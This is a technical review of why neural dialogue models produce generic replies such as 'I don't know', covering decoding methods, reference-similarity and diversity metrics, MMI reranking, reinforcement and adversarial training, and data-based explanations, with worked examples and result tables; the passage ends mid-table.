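# Generic replies in neural dialogue generation, and the trade-off between matching reference replies and diversity

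## What generic replies are and how generated replies are scored

Neural dialogue generation uses neural networks to write replies in open-ended conversation. The network learns from a large collection of exchanges between people, then composes its own replies word by word. Several research groups built the first such systems around 2015 and soon found that their systems answered very different messages with the same few safe sentences. A generic reply is one that fits almost any message and has little to do with the particular one it answers. "I don't know" is the standard example.

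Researchers disagree about why models produce generic replies and how to tell whether a remedy works. Some of the usual scores measure how close a reply is to what a person said, while others measure how varied the replies are. It is not clear that a model can improve on both at once.

The best-known demonstration of generic replies comes from Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*. They trained a network on 20 million pairs of lines from OpenSubtitles, a database of film subtitles, and listed its most probable replies to three simple questions.

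| Question | Top-ranked reply | A specific reply lower on the list |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | I don't know. (−0.86) | I'm going home. (−1.09) |
| What is your name? | I don't know. (−0.91) | My name is Robert. (−1.55) |
| How old are you? | I don't know. (−0.79) | Twenty-five. (−1.64) |

The numbers are average log probabilities per word, so a value nearer zero means a more probable reply. If the logarithms are natural, "I don't know" averages a probability of about 0.40 per word as an answer to "What is your name?", and "My name is Robert" about 0.21. "I'm going home" was among the top eight replies to its question. For the other two questions, the team picked the examples by hand from much further down a list of more than 200 candidates. So the network had learned how people give their names and ages, but it gave those answers less probability than a non-answer.

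The pattern extended beyond the three questions. Four strings made up 32% of all the replies the subtitle model generated in testing: "Oh my god", "I don't know", "I don't know what you are talking about", and a sentence saying that something is not a good idea. In the training data, only 0.45% of sentences contained "I don't know". The two figures are not directly comparable, since two of the four strings don't include that phrase, and Li and colleagues considered 0.45% a high rate for such a varied collection. Even so, copying alone can't easily explain the gap, and something between the training data and the finished reply seems to amplify the stock phrases.

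Simple messages tended not to get generic replies. For example, a second model, which the same team trained on Twitter conversations, generated "I'm good, thanks" in reply to "How are you doing?" But when someone wrote that they were waiting with biscuits, it generated "I have no idea what you're talking about."

Generic replies make a conversation hard to continue, although a single one does little harm and people give them too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) let two copies of a model trained on subtitles talk to each other. Asked its age, one copy answered "I'm 16", and the other queried the number. Within a few turns they were stuck in a loop, with one repeating "I don't know what you are talking about" and the other replying each time that its partner didn't know what it was saying. This happened even though the researchers had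 already reranked the model's replies to make them less generic.

### How a model produces a reply

Chatbots have used generic replies from the start. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), Jiwei Li's doctoral dissertation, traces the history of chatbots back to ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which searched a message for keywords and applied a hand-written rule to each. When it found no keyword, it used a generic response or a sentence from earlier in the conversation. The programmer had included the generic responses deliberately. Later systems looked up a similar conversation in a database and copied the reply. In 2011 Alan Ritter and colleagues treated replying as translating a message into a response, and used the statistical translation software of the time.

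Neural models kept the translation idea but dropped most of the components. *A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) described an early and influential one, trained on 62 million subtitle sentences. The model could hold a simple conversation. When told "my name is david" and asked for the name, it answered "david". It was weaker on open questions, answering "i don't know" when asked about the purpose of emotions and again later when asked for things that would be immoral to do. Vinyals and Le listed short and sometimes unsatisfying answers among its drawbacks.

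These systems use an encoder-decoder model, also called a sequence-to-sequence model. The encoder is a network that reads the message one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each word. The final hidden state serves as a summary of the message. The decoder, a second network, starts from that summary and computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary as the first word of the reply. Once a word is chosen, the decoder takes it as input, updates its own state and computes probabilities for the next word. This repeats until the decoder produces a special symbol that marks the end of the reply.

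The probability of a whole reply is then the product of the probabilities of its words, each one depending on the message and on the words before it:

p(reply | message) = p(word 1 | message) × p(word 2 | word 1, message) × p(word 3 | words 1 and 2, message) × …

Large language models have since replaced these systems. Most have no separate encoder, but they still build replies from next-word probabilities.

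Maximum likelihood training adjusts the networks' parameters to make the recorded replies as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the sum of −log p over all the words in those replies, where p is the probability the model gives each word. A word given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a word given 0.01 adds 4.6. During training the decoder receives the person's actual previous words, but in use it receives only the words it has generated itself. Each training example also credits only the recorded reply, so if someone answered "Robert", the model gets no credit for "Call me Bob", even if that would have done just as well.

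A trained model outputs probabilities, and a separate procedure called decoding turns them into a sentence. There are three basic ways to decode.

Greedy search takes the most probable word at every step, which does not always produce the most probable sentence. Suppose a model is answering "What is your name?" and, using made-up numbers, gives "my" a probability of 0.4 as the first word and "I" 0.35. Greedy search takes "my" and continues with "name" (0.9) and "is" (close to 1). The next word should be a name, but there are so many names that even the most likely, "Robert", has a probability of only 0.05. The whole reply has a probability of about 0.018. If the search had started with "I", it could have continued with "don't" (0.6) and "know" (0.9), for a total of about 0.19, ten times as much.

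Beam search guards against this by keeping K partial replies, where K is the beam size. At each step, the computer extends each partial reply by its K most likely next words and keeps the best K of the results. A beam of two is enough to find "I don't know" in the example above. More thorough search can therefore make replies more generic. Li and colleagues observed this on Twitter data, where greedy search produced more varied replies than a beam of 200.

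Sampling draws each word at random according to its probability, so the same message can get a different reply each time. A setting called temperature, τ, controls how strongly the draw favors likely words. The computer raises every word's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As τ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy search.

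The decoding method, which is applied after training, greatly affects how varied a model's replies are. In *Latent Variable Dialogue Models and their Diversity*, Cao and Clark (2017) trained one encoder-decoder on film subtitles and decoded its replies to 200 prompts in different ways. With a beam of two, 35% of the replies were unique, compared with 78% when they sampled at a temperature of τ = 0.35. They chose that temperature because sampling at full temperature had produced "meaningless jumbles of words".

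### Scores for closeness to a reference reply

To test a model, researchers usually set aside some recorded conversations, give the model the messages, and compare its output with the reply the person gave, called the reference reply. A reference-similarity metric scores how similar the two replies are. The common metrics come from other fields, mostly machine translation.

BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published in 2002, counts shared word sequences. For a given length n, it takes all the n-word sequences (n-grams) in the generated replies and computes the share that also occur in the corresponding references. A sequence counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so that "the the the" can't score well by repetition. This share is the precision, pₙ. Very short replies could reach a high precision cheaply, so a brevity penalty lowers the score when the generated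 replies, with c words in total, are shorter than the references, with r words:

BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N), where BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

BLEU-1 counts only single-word matches, while BLEU-4, the usual version, combines matches of one to four words. Because the formula multiplies the precisions for each length, one zero makes the score zero. Short replies often share no four-word sequence with their reference, so many implementations add a small correction called smoothing. BLEU was designed with several references per sentence in mind, but dialogue researchers have mostly had one, which creates problems for messages with many good answers.

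Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, set out to repair several weaknesses of BLEU. Their metric pairs up individual words in the two sentences, first identical words, then words with the same stem ("computer" and "computers"), then synonyms. From the pairs it computes precision P, the share of the generated words that found a partner, and recall R, the share of the reference words that did. It combines them with most of the weight on recall, then subtracts a penalty for scattered matches, where a chunk is an unbroken run of paired words in the same order in both sentences:

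METEOR = [10PR / (R + 9P)] × [1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matched words)³]

If the generated reply is "My name is Robert" and the reference is "My name is John", three of the four words in each sentence match, so P, R and the first bracket are all 0.75. The three matches form one chunk, so the penalty is 0.5 × (1/3)³, or about 0.02. The reply scores 0.74 even though it gives the wrong name.

Embedding similarity is meant to compare meanings. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) describes three ways to apply this to whole replies. The simplest, the embedding average, adds up the embeddings of all the words in a reply, scales the result to length 1, does the same for the reference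 and takes the cosine of the angle between the two. A cosine of 1 means that they point in the same direction. Greedy matching instead matches words one by one, and vector extrema keeps only the most extreme value in each position of the lists.

### Scores for diversity

Diversity metrics do not require reference replies. The most widely used is distinct-n, the number of different n-grams in a set of generated replies divided by the total number of n-grams in the set. A score of 1 means that no n-gram is repeated. When Li and colleagues introduced distinct-n, they divided by the total number of words even for two-word sequences, so their distinct-2 scores are somewhat lower than they would be under the later definition.

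Word entropy measures how rare the words are. Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, define it for a reply U of |U| words as

H = −(1/|U|) × Σ log₂ p(w)

where the sum runs over the words w in the reply and p(w) is the word's frequency in the training data. A word that makes up one in 32 of the training words contributes 5 bits, and one that makes up one in 65,536 contributes 16. Replies built from everyday words score low, and a name or a technical term pulls the average up.

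This example uses the questions from the subtitle study to calculate BLEU-1 and distinct-n by hand. Suppose the people in the test conversations had answered "I'm fixing the car", "My name is John" and "I turned eight", which makes 11 reference words if "I'm" counts as one. Three sets of replies would then score as follows.

| Replies to the three questions, in order | BLEU-1 | distinct-1 | distinct-2 |
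|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", three times | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| "I don't know", "I haven't a clue", "I couldn't tell you" | 0.09 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| "I'm going home", "My name is Robert", "Twenty-five" | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The top row has nine words, and only the "I" in the third reply matches. Its precision is 1/9, the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 11/9) = 0.80, and the product is 0.09. Three of the nine words are different, as are two of the six word pairs, so distinct-1 and distinct-2 are both 0.33. (Under the original definition, distinct-2 would be 2/9, or 0.22.) In the bottom row, four of the eight words match ("I'm", "my", "name" and "is"), so the precision is 4/8, the brevity penalty is 0.69, and the product is 0.34. No word is repeated, so both diversity scores are at their maximum.

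The specific replies score better on every measure here, but this result depends on their exact wording. If "My name is Robert" is changed to "Call me Robert", which is just as good an answer, their BLEU-1 falls to 0.08, slightly below the score for saying "I don't know" three times.

The middle row reflects a distinction between diverse and informative replies that Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018) draw in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*. A system that keeps rewording "I don't know" gives diverse replies that aren't informative. Their example of informative replies that aren't diverse is a system that always gives "I like music" and never "I like jazz". Distinct-2 cannot separate the middle row from the bottom one, because it counts word sequences without regard to their content.

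Diversity scores are far smaller on real test sets, because words like "I" and "the" recur in thousands of replies. Csaky and colleagues computed 17 metrics on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. They scored replies from a transformer, a newer type of encoder-decoder, along with the replies people had given and replies picked at random from the training data. The transformer's scores below are from the point in training when it best predicted held-out conversations.

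| Source of the replies | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | distinct-1 | distinct-2 | Word entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.142 | 0.119 | 0.029 | 0.149 | 7.30 |
| People (the references) | 1 | 1 | 0.049 | 0.362 | 8.39 |
| Random picks | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.058 | 0.379 | 8.40 |

The model's distinct-2 score was less than half that of the people it had learned from, which illustrates the generic-reply problem. The random picks look as varied as the human replies because they are human replies attached to the wrong messages, and neither distinct-n nor word entropy takes the message into account. BLEU-1 does separate the model from the random picks, but BLEU-4 with smoothing puts the random picks slightly ahead.

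None of these numbers measure relevance, or how well a reply fits the message and the conversation before it. Researchers mostly rely on human judges for that, and the judges' instructions affect the results. Li and colleagues told judges comparing pairs of replies to prefer the more specific one, so their results partly reflect that instruction.

### Two kinds of diversity

"Diversity" has two meanings in this literature, and papers do not always specify which one they use. Corpus-level diversity, a term used in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (Jiang and de Rijke, 2018), is variety across a model's replies to different messages. Per-message diversity is variety across several replies to the same message.

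A model's replies can vary across messages without varying for any one message, and vice versa. Greedy search always gives the same reply to the same message, so its per-message diversity is zero, yet its replies to a thousand different messages could all differ. A program that ignored the message and picked at random from 20 stock phrases would usually give varied replies if someone sent it the same message five times, but it would have only 20 different replies across a thousand messages.

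In one of Cao and Clark's experiments, replies repeated both within a prompt and across prompts. They built a model with an extra random input and generated five replies to every prompt. With the randomness turned off, the five replies to a prompt were identical, which limited the share of unique replies to 20%. The measured share was 7%, because different prompts also received the same replies. With moderate randomness, the share rose to 63%.

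Most of those extra replies were probably not usable. In a separate test on 50 prompts, annotators judged about 1.2 of every five replies acceptable, both for this model and for ordinary sampling.

The complaint about "I don't know" replies is mainly about corpus-level diversity. Li and colleagues wanted a single nontrivial reply to each message, and distinct-n suits that aim when it is computed over a test set with one reply per message. Per-message diversity matters more to researchers who want a model to be able to produce many of the acceptable replies to the same message.

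### Five explanations

Explanations for generic replies differ on where the problem arises between the training data and the finished reply, but more than one can be correct. Jiang and de Rijke compared several of them in 2018 and expected each to account for part of the problem.

- Li and colleagues blame the objective: a reply that is common everywhere can have a high probability given any particular message, so they favour a criterion, maximum mutual information, that discounts replies for being probable in general.
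- For Csaky and colleagues the trouble starts in the conversations used for training, where "I don't know" follows all sorts of messages and an open question like "What did you do today?" has many different answers.
- The structure of the model is at fault according to Zhao, Zhao and Eskenazi (2017), in *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, who add a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that can stand for which of several possible intentions a reply carries out.
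- Jiang and de Rijke suspect the word probabilities themselves, which in their examples pile up too heavily on a single next word and do so more and more as the reply goes on.
- The remaining explanation is that the probabilities may be good enough and the mistake lies in always choosing the most probable reply, a view that gains support from the jump from 35% to 78% unique replies when Cao and Clark changed only the decoding.

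## The view that maximising likelihood is the wrong goal

In maximum likelihood training, a network learns how probable each reply is given the message, and most early systems then searched for the most probable reply. Li and colleagues object that a good reply should not only be probable given the message but also let a reader work out what the message was. "Twenty-five" suggests a question about someone's age, whereas "I don't know" could answer almost anything.

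The argument holds even for a network that estimates every probability correctly. "What is your name?" has many possible answers, so each has a small share of the probability, while most evasive replies use one of a few stock phrases. Jiwei Li observes in *Teaching Machines to Converse* that dull replies resemble one another more than diverse replies do. A search for the most probable reply can therefore return "I don't know" even if most people would give their names.

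### Maximum mutual information

The alternative that Li and colleagues propose is maximum mutual information (MMI), a criterion that speech recognition researchers introduced in the 1980s. For a message S and a reply T, the quantity to maximise is

log [p(S, T) / (p(S) × p(T))] = log p(T|S) − log p(T)

Here p(T|S) is the probability of the reply given this message, and p(T) is its probability when the message is unknown. The result is zero if the message makes no difference to how likely the reply is, and it grows as the message makes the reply more likely than usual. Li and colleagues add a weight λ, which sets how heavily to penalise replies that are common in general:

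score = log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

This objective is ordinary likelihood at λ = 0 and full mutual information at λ = 1. It is called MMI-antiLM because it subtracts the score of a language model (a model of how probable a sentence is by itself).

Bayes' theorem allows p(T) to be replaced by p(S) × p(T|S) / p(S|T). Making this substitution in the score and splitting up the logarithm gives a second form with three terms. The term −λ log p(S) depends only on the message, so it is the same for every candidate reply and can be dropped.

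The other two make up MMI-bidi, short for bidirectional:

score = (1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T)

This formula expresses the opening argument. One term measures how well the reply follows from the message, and the other measures how well the message follows from the reply.

Some made-up numbers show the effect. Suppose that someone asks "What are you doing?" and that "I don't know" has a probability of 0.10 as a reply to this question and 0.05 as a reply in general. "I'm going home" has 0.06 and 0.002. The first form, with natural logarithms, gives these scores:

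| λ | "I don't know" | "I'm going home" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.30 | −2.81 |
| 0.1 | −2.00 | −2.19 |
| 0.2 | −1.70 | −1.57 |
| 0.5 | −0.80 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 3.40 |

The question makes "I don't know" twice as likely as usual and "I'm going home" 30 times as likely. The specific reply scores higher once λ exceeds log(0.10/0.06) / log(0.05/0.002), or about 0.16. The second formula ranks the replies the same way. If the question has a probability of 0.001, its probability given the reply is 0.002 for "I don't know" and 0.03 for "I'm going home". At λ = 0.5, the specific reply scores 1.10 higher under either formula.

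### From the formula to a working system

Although Li and colleagues call MMI an objective function in their title, they trained their models with ordinary maximum likelihood and used MMI only to choose replies. They did this partly because retraining for every value of λ would have taken too long. Their experiments therefore provide more evidence about how to choose a reply than about how to train a model.

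Each form also needed a workaround. MMI-antiLM gives a bonus to sentences that are rare in general, and garbled sentences are the rarest of all. In theory, the first term should outweigh the bonus whenever λ is below 1, because a garbled sentence is also very improbable as a reply. In practice, some garbled sentences were still chosen, because very small probabilities are hard to estimate and errors in them can change which reply scores highest. In the example above, with λ at 0.5, a garbled string with a general probability of one in a trillion would score higher than "I'm going home" if the dialogue model mistakenly gave it a probability slightly above one in a million.

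To reduce ungrammatical output, Li and colleagues applied the penalty only to the first few words of a reply. The penalty increases diversity most there, because the opening of a sentence largely determines the rest. The ungrammatical stretches tended to come later, where the message has less influence on the decoder. Li and colleagues also added a term for the length of the reply.

MMI-bidi needs a backward model to supply p(S|T), which is a second network trained with messages and replies swapped. This model can only score a finished reply, and there are far too many possible replies to generate and score them all. So the system first runs a beam search with a beam size of 200, using ordinary likelihood, to produce a long list of candidates. It then reranks the list by a weighted sum of the forward score, the backward score and the length. The candidates are mostly grammatical because they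 come from the forward model, but reranking can only promote a specific reply if it is already on the list.

### The original results

Li and colleagues tested both forms on Twitter conversations and on dialogue from film scripts, using models trained on subtitles for the film test. They attribute the film test's lower BLEU scores (on a scale of 0 to 100) mainly to its having only one reference reply per message.

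| Test data | Method | BLEU | distinct-1 | distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Likelihood, beam of 200 | 4.31 | 0.023 | 0.107 |
| Twitter | Likelihood, greedy search | 4.51 | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| Twitter | MMI-antiLM | 4.86 | 0.033 | 0.175 |
| Twitter | MMI-bidi | 5.22 | 0.051 | 0.270 |
| Film dialogue | Likelihood | 1.28 | 0.0056 | 0.0136 |
| Film dialogue | MMI-antiLM | 1.74 | 0.0184 | 0.066 |
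| Film dialogue | MMI-bidi | 1.44 | 0.0103 | 0.0303 |

Crowdworkers then compared pairs of replies to 1,000 of the Twitter messages, with five judges for each pair. MMI-bidi gained 0.11 on average over beam search (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14) and 0.08 over greedy search (0.04 to 0.11). It gained 0.29 (0.25 to 0.32) over an older phrase-based translation system, even though that system had higher distinct-n scores.

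The set-up favoured MMI in several ways. Li and colleagues tuned λ, which the plain likelihood model doesn't have, to maximise BLEU on held-out conversations. They also used Twitter test conversations selected partly for interesting replies, which is one reason BLEU and diversity could rise together. Judges were told to prefer specific replies. In a separate evaluation without that instruction, judges gave MMI-bidi 3.84 out of 5, but they rated no other system, so there is no baseline score to compare it with.

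The replies were more specific, but not always better. For the question "How old are you?", the MMI-antiLM model ranked "Twenty-eight" and "Twenty-four" highest, followed by "Long." When someone on Twitter asked how long it takes to learn a drill, the likelihood model produced "I don't even know" and MMI-bidi produced "Like 2 weeks ago!!"

On film dialogue, MMI-bidi did worse than MMI-antiLM, and Li and colleagues attribute this to candidate lists that were still conservative. Li's dissertation reports the opposite order, with a BLEU of 7.16 for likelihood, 7.60 for MMI-antiLM and 8.26 for MMI-bidi. It also describes a beam search that produces more varied candidates, which would help reranking. But the likelihood baseline's score is more than five times its score in the original paper, so something else probably changed too.

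### Later tests of MMI

Several teams have since compared their own methods with MMI. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Reddit and Twitter, and Cui, Lian and colleagues (2019), in *DAL*, on the Chinese network Sina Weibo. Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020), in *SMRT Chatbots*, and Zhou, Li and Li (2021), in *Learning from Perturbations*, applied it to transformers trained on DailyDialog. Zhou, Li and Li also tested it on subtitles. The table gives distinct-2 with and without MMI-bidi. Models and test sets differ between rows, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable.

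| Study | Conversations | Likelihood | MMI-bidi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Twitter | 0.107 | 0.270 |
| Li and colleagues | Film dialogue | 0.014 | 0.030 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reddit | 0.153 | 0.127 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Twitter | 0.084 | 0.105 |
| Cui and colleagues | Weibo | 0.137 | 0.143 |
| Khayrallah and Sedoc | DailyDialog | 0.116 | 0.101 |
| Zhou and colleagues | DailyDialog | 0.063 | 0.093 |
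| Zhou and colleagues | Subtitles | 0.054 | 0.121 |

The effect ranges from a large gain to a loss, and the two DailyDialog studies disagree about its direction. Khayrallah and Sedoc reranked 100 candidates per message and tried five values of λ. The smallest, 0.1, gave the best reference-similarity scores but still lowered METEOR from 12.8 to 12.7 on a 100-point scale. A weight of 0.1 would not have changed the top-ranked reply in the worked example above, but the small weight doesn't explain why diversity fell.

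Some of the variation probably comes from the candidate list, which beam search tends to fill with near-duplicates. For "What is your name?", the top three candidates in the original subtitle experiment were "I don't know" with a full stop, with an exclamation mark and with "sir" at the end. *Learning to Decode for Future Success* (2017) argues that beam search has already favoured candidates with high forward probability, so reranking can come too late to have much effect.

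Li's diverse beam search ranks the continuations of each partial reply and subtracts a penalty from their scores that grows with the rank. This makes the search less likely to choose a second-best continuation of one opening over the best continuation of another. *A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation* (2016) suggests that the penalty makes reranking more effective. Reranking raised BLEU by 0.58 with candidates from ordinary beam search and by 0.79 with candidates from the diverse version. On the long examples, the gains were 0.28 and 0.62.

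Cui and colleagues point out that a short list may contain no unusual replies, but lengthening it brings in replies that barely fit the message, and reranking may pick one of those. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Dialogue Generation* (2020) avoids the list by generating the words of a reply independently of one another, so the backward model can score each word as soon as it appears.

### Echoes and relevance

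Zhou and colleagues found that a reply can score well on MMI by repeating the message. In their example, the message is "What have you done with him in the bar last night?" A natural answer is "Nothing at all", but the top reply under MMI was "I have done nothing with him in the bar last night." The repetition adds no information and makes the question very easy to guess from the reply.

To measure this, they computed the word overlap between each reply and the message before it. On DailyDialog the overlap was 15.6 for the likelihood model and 31.5 for MMI-bidi. They suspect that the backward term, p(S|T), caused the increase. But MMI-antiLM, which lacks that term, also raised the overlap, to 26.7. Since the two forms are equivalent by Bayes' theorem, the problem seems to lie in the criterion itself. Some overlap is normal, and without a figure for human replies it is hard to tell how much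 is too much. But the judges did notice the repetition. They rated the diversity of MMI-bidi at 3.02 out of 5, against 3.05 for plain likelihood, even though MMI-bidi had the higher distinct-2.

Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020) raise a more basic objection in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*. They argue that MMI-bidi measures relevance, because it scores how predictable the message is from the reply, and does not address diversity in any broad sense. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which treat relevance and informativeness as separate requirements. For example, "I don't know" is a relevant but uninformative answer to a question about the colour of grass.

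How far this objection goes depends on the kind of diversity. Zhang and colleagues use the identity

I(S, T) = H(T) − H(T|S)

where I is the average mutual information between messages and replies. H stands for entropy, a measure of unpredictability: H(T) is the variety of replies across all messages, and H(T|S) is the variety that remains once the message is known. Take a chatbot that receives four equally common messages. If it gives them all the same reply, both entropies are zero and so is the mutual information. If each message has its own fixed reply, H(T) is 2 bits, H(T|S) is zero, and the mutual information is 2 bits. If the chatbot picks one of four replies at random whatever the message, both entropies are 2 bits and the mutual information is zero again.

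Mutual information therefore rises with diversity across the corpus, as long as the variety depends on the message, but falls with diversity among the possible replies to a single message. This was a minor drawback for Li and colleagues, who wanted one nontrivial reply to each message. When they added a technique that makes candidate replies differ from one another, the wording became more varied but the meaning did not. For example, "I haven't a clue" might replace "I don't know".

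Khayrallah and Sedoc also argue that the fault needs fixing before decoding. In a transformer trained on DailyDialog, "I don't know" scored higher than the recorded reply for 71.5% of the training messages. Tuning the training settings, including vocabulary size and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), cut this to 4.7%. The tuned model still learned by likelihood, which counts against the view that likelihood is to blame. But these were replies that the model had trained on, and the judges' average rating for interestingness rose only from 2.6 to 2.7 out of 5.

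### Changing the training itself

Zhang and colleagues similarly object that MMI reweighs candidates but leaves the model that generates them unchanged. Several methods therefore build a different goal into training.

The 2016 reinforcement learning system by Li and colleagues was an early one. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for each. Here an action is a whole reply, and training raises the probability of replies that earn more than a baseline reward. The researchers started from a maximum likelihood model and first used mutual information as the reward. Then they let two copies of the model talk to each other for up to five turns and rewarded each reply a for its effect on the conversation. The reward had three parts:

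- Ease of answering: −log p(s|a), averaged over the words of each dull reply s and over a hand-written list of eight such replies. It is high when a dull reply is unlikely to come next.
- New information: −log cos(h₁, h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the encoder's summaries of two consecutive turns by the same speaker. It is low when a speaker repeats itself.
- Coherence: log p(a | previous turns) + log p(previous turn | a), each divided by the number of words it covers. This is close to MMI-bidi.

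Coherence had a weight of 0.5 and the other two had 0.25 each.

| Training or selection | Turns before a dull or repeated reply | distinct-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.68 | 0.015 | 1.17 |
| Mutual information | 3.40 | 0.031 | 1.44 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.48 | 0.041 | 1.28 |

The number of turns is not an independent test, because the count stops when a reply matches one of eight dull phrases, and the reward uses a similar list. Human judgments are better evidence. Judges preferred the reinforcement learning system to the mutual information model in 72% of simulated conversations and preferred the mutual information model in 12%, but for single replies the split was only 40% to 36%. The system had learned to keep a conversation going, often by ending its reply with a question. Asked for its full name, it replied "What's yours?" It could still get stuck in longer loops,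 with two copies of the system repeatedly asking each other's name and age. Li and colleagues concede that a hand-written reward can't cover everything that makes a good conversation, and suggest that rewards from people would be better.

Zhang and colleagues' method, adversarial information maximization (AIM), combines two training signals. The first comes from a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell human replies from generated ones. The generator trains to make them indistinguishable, which should discourage it from producing less variety than people do. The second signal is mutual information. Computing it exactly is impractical, so they use a lower bound:

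I(S, T) ≥ H(S) + average of log q(S|T)

where q is a backward model that guesses the message from the generated reply. Since H(S) depends only on the messages, training can concentrate on the last term. The backward model may become bland too and guess the same message for many replies. A dual version, DAIM, therefore gives both directions the same treatment.

| Method, on Reddit | BLEU | distinct-2 |
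|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1.85 | 0.153 |
| MMI-bidi | 1.87 | 0.127 |
| Discriminator only | 1.83 | 0.199 |
| AIM | 2.04 | 0.205 |
| DAIM | 1.93 | 0.220 |
| People | – | 0.616 |

Most of the added diversity came from the discriminator, while the mutual information term mainly raised BLEU. Judges preferred DAIM to MMI for informativeness by a small but statistically significant margin, 51.6% to 48.4%, and found the two about equally relevant. They preferred human replies to DAIM's by 61.5% to 38.5%. DAIM took about 3.5 times as much computation to train as the likelihood model.

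Cui and colleagues' dual adversarial learning (DAL) also trains a forward and a backward model, but links them through a constraint:

p(S) × p(T|S) = p(T) × p(S|T)

Training penalises the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides of the constraint. The reasoning is that "I don't know" follows so many messages that the backward model can't assign a high probability to any one. A reply about the Indian restaurant around the corner suggests a question about dinner, so the backward model can give that question a higher probability, and the constraint then raises the forward probability of the reply too.

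The constraint is Bayes' theorem, however, and two perfectly trained likelihood models would already satisfy it. Any benefit therefore comes from correcting errors in imperfect models, rather than from replacing the goal. It did help on Weibo, where distinct-2 rose from 0.137 to 0.209. Judges' average score, on a scale from 0 to 2, rose from 0.47 for likelihood to 0.73 with the constraint and 0.78 with discriminators as well. An earlier adversarial method without the constraint reached 0.77 with a distinct-2 of only 0.145, so the constraint contributed more to variety than to rated quality. *Improving Response Quality with Backward Reasoning in Open-domain Dialogue Systems* (2021) also trains in both directions, but connects them through a shared latent variable.

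Zhou and colleagues wanted to avoid the echoes that MMI encourages. Conventional adversarial training alters a model's input slightly and teaches it to give the same output. Their inverse adversarial training damages the conversation so far, for example by shuffling the turns, replacing some of them or deleting all the nouns, and teaches the model that its reply should change. The reward for a reply Y is

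R = log p(Y | real conversation) − log p(Y | damaged conversation)

If "I don't know" has a probability of 0.10 after the real conversation and 0.09 after the damaged one, its reward is about 0.1. If "I'm going home" falls from 0.06 to 0.003, its reward is 3.0. The formula closely resembles MMI-antiLM at λ = 1, except that it uses the damaged conversation where MMI-antiLM uses no conversation. A second term penalises the model for giving a reply after the damaged conversation when the gap between the two log probabilities is too small.

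On DailyDialog this raised distinct-2 from 0.063 to 0.098 and left the overlap with the previous message almost unchanged, at 15.4. Twenty graduate students chatted with each system and rated the diversity of this one at 3.34 out of 5, compared with 3.05 for likelihood. MMI-antiLM had a higher distinct-2, 0.113, but a diversity rating of only 3.10.

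## The view that the training conversations cause the problem

The remedies above change the training objective but not the data. Other researchers look for the cause in the data. The encoder-decoder came from machine translation, and recorded conversations differ from translated sentences in two ways that could make the same network produce dull replies.

A message has many acceptable replies with different meanings, which researchers call the one-to-many property. *Multi-Referenced Training for Dialogue Response Generation* (Zhao and Kawahara, 2020) gives the example "I like cheese", to which people might reply "Me too", "I find it disgusting" or "What type of cheese?" A sentence also has many acceptable translations, but they all mean the same thing and share most of their words.

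The mapping from messages to replies is also many-to-one, because people give the same reply to many different messages. *Not All Dialogues are Created Equal* (2017) notes that neutral replies such as "Perhaps" make up a substantial part of the usual dialogue datasets. In translation, by contrast, a German sentence corresponds to only a handful of English ones.

Training conversations favour stock phrases because the probability is split among the many specific replies that could suit a message, while "I don't know" appears as a reply in thousands of unrelated examples. The data also rarely show the full range of replies to any one message. Csaky and colleagues counted about 72,000 different messages in DailyDialog, of which 60,000 occur with only one reply. The network therefore has to learn this range from the replies to similar messages.

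### A translation system trained on mismatched pairs

If the training data cause generic replies, a translation system trained on data that resemble conversation should produce generic output too. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?* They trained one encoder-decoder on 221,000 exchanges from films and another of the same kind on 5.8 million English-German sentence pairs. The film model's replies were 19% shorter than those in the scripts and used words that were more common. The translations nearly matched human translations in both respects.

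Wei and colleagues then shuffled the German sentences in part of the translation data, so that each English sentence in that part was paired with a random German one. They left the model and its settings unchanged.

| Training data | Length (% of reference) | Word rarity | Vocabulary entropy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film dialogue | 81.3 | 8.08 | 7.92 | 1.84 |
| Translation, unshuffled | 98.9 | 11.1 | 9.98 | 27.2 |
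| 25% shuffled | 97.9 | 10.9 | 9.81 | 24.4 |
| 50% shuffled | 96.6 | 10.8 | 9.66 | 21.1 |
| 75% shuffled | 92.6 | 10.6 | 9.39 | 17.2 |
| 100% shuffled | 74.0 | 9.34 | 4.46 | 0.024 |

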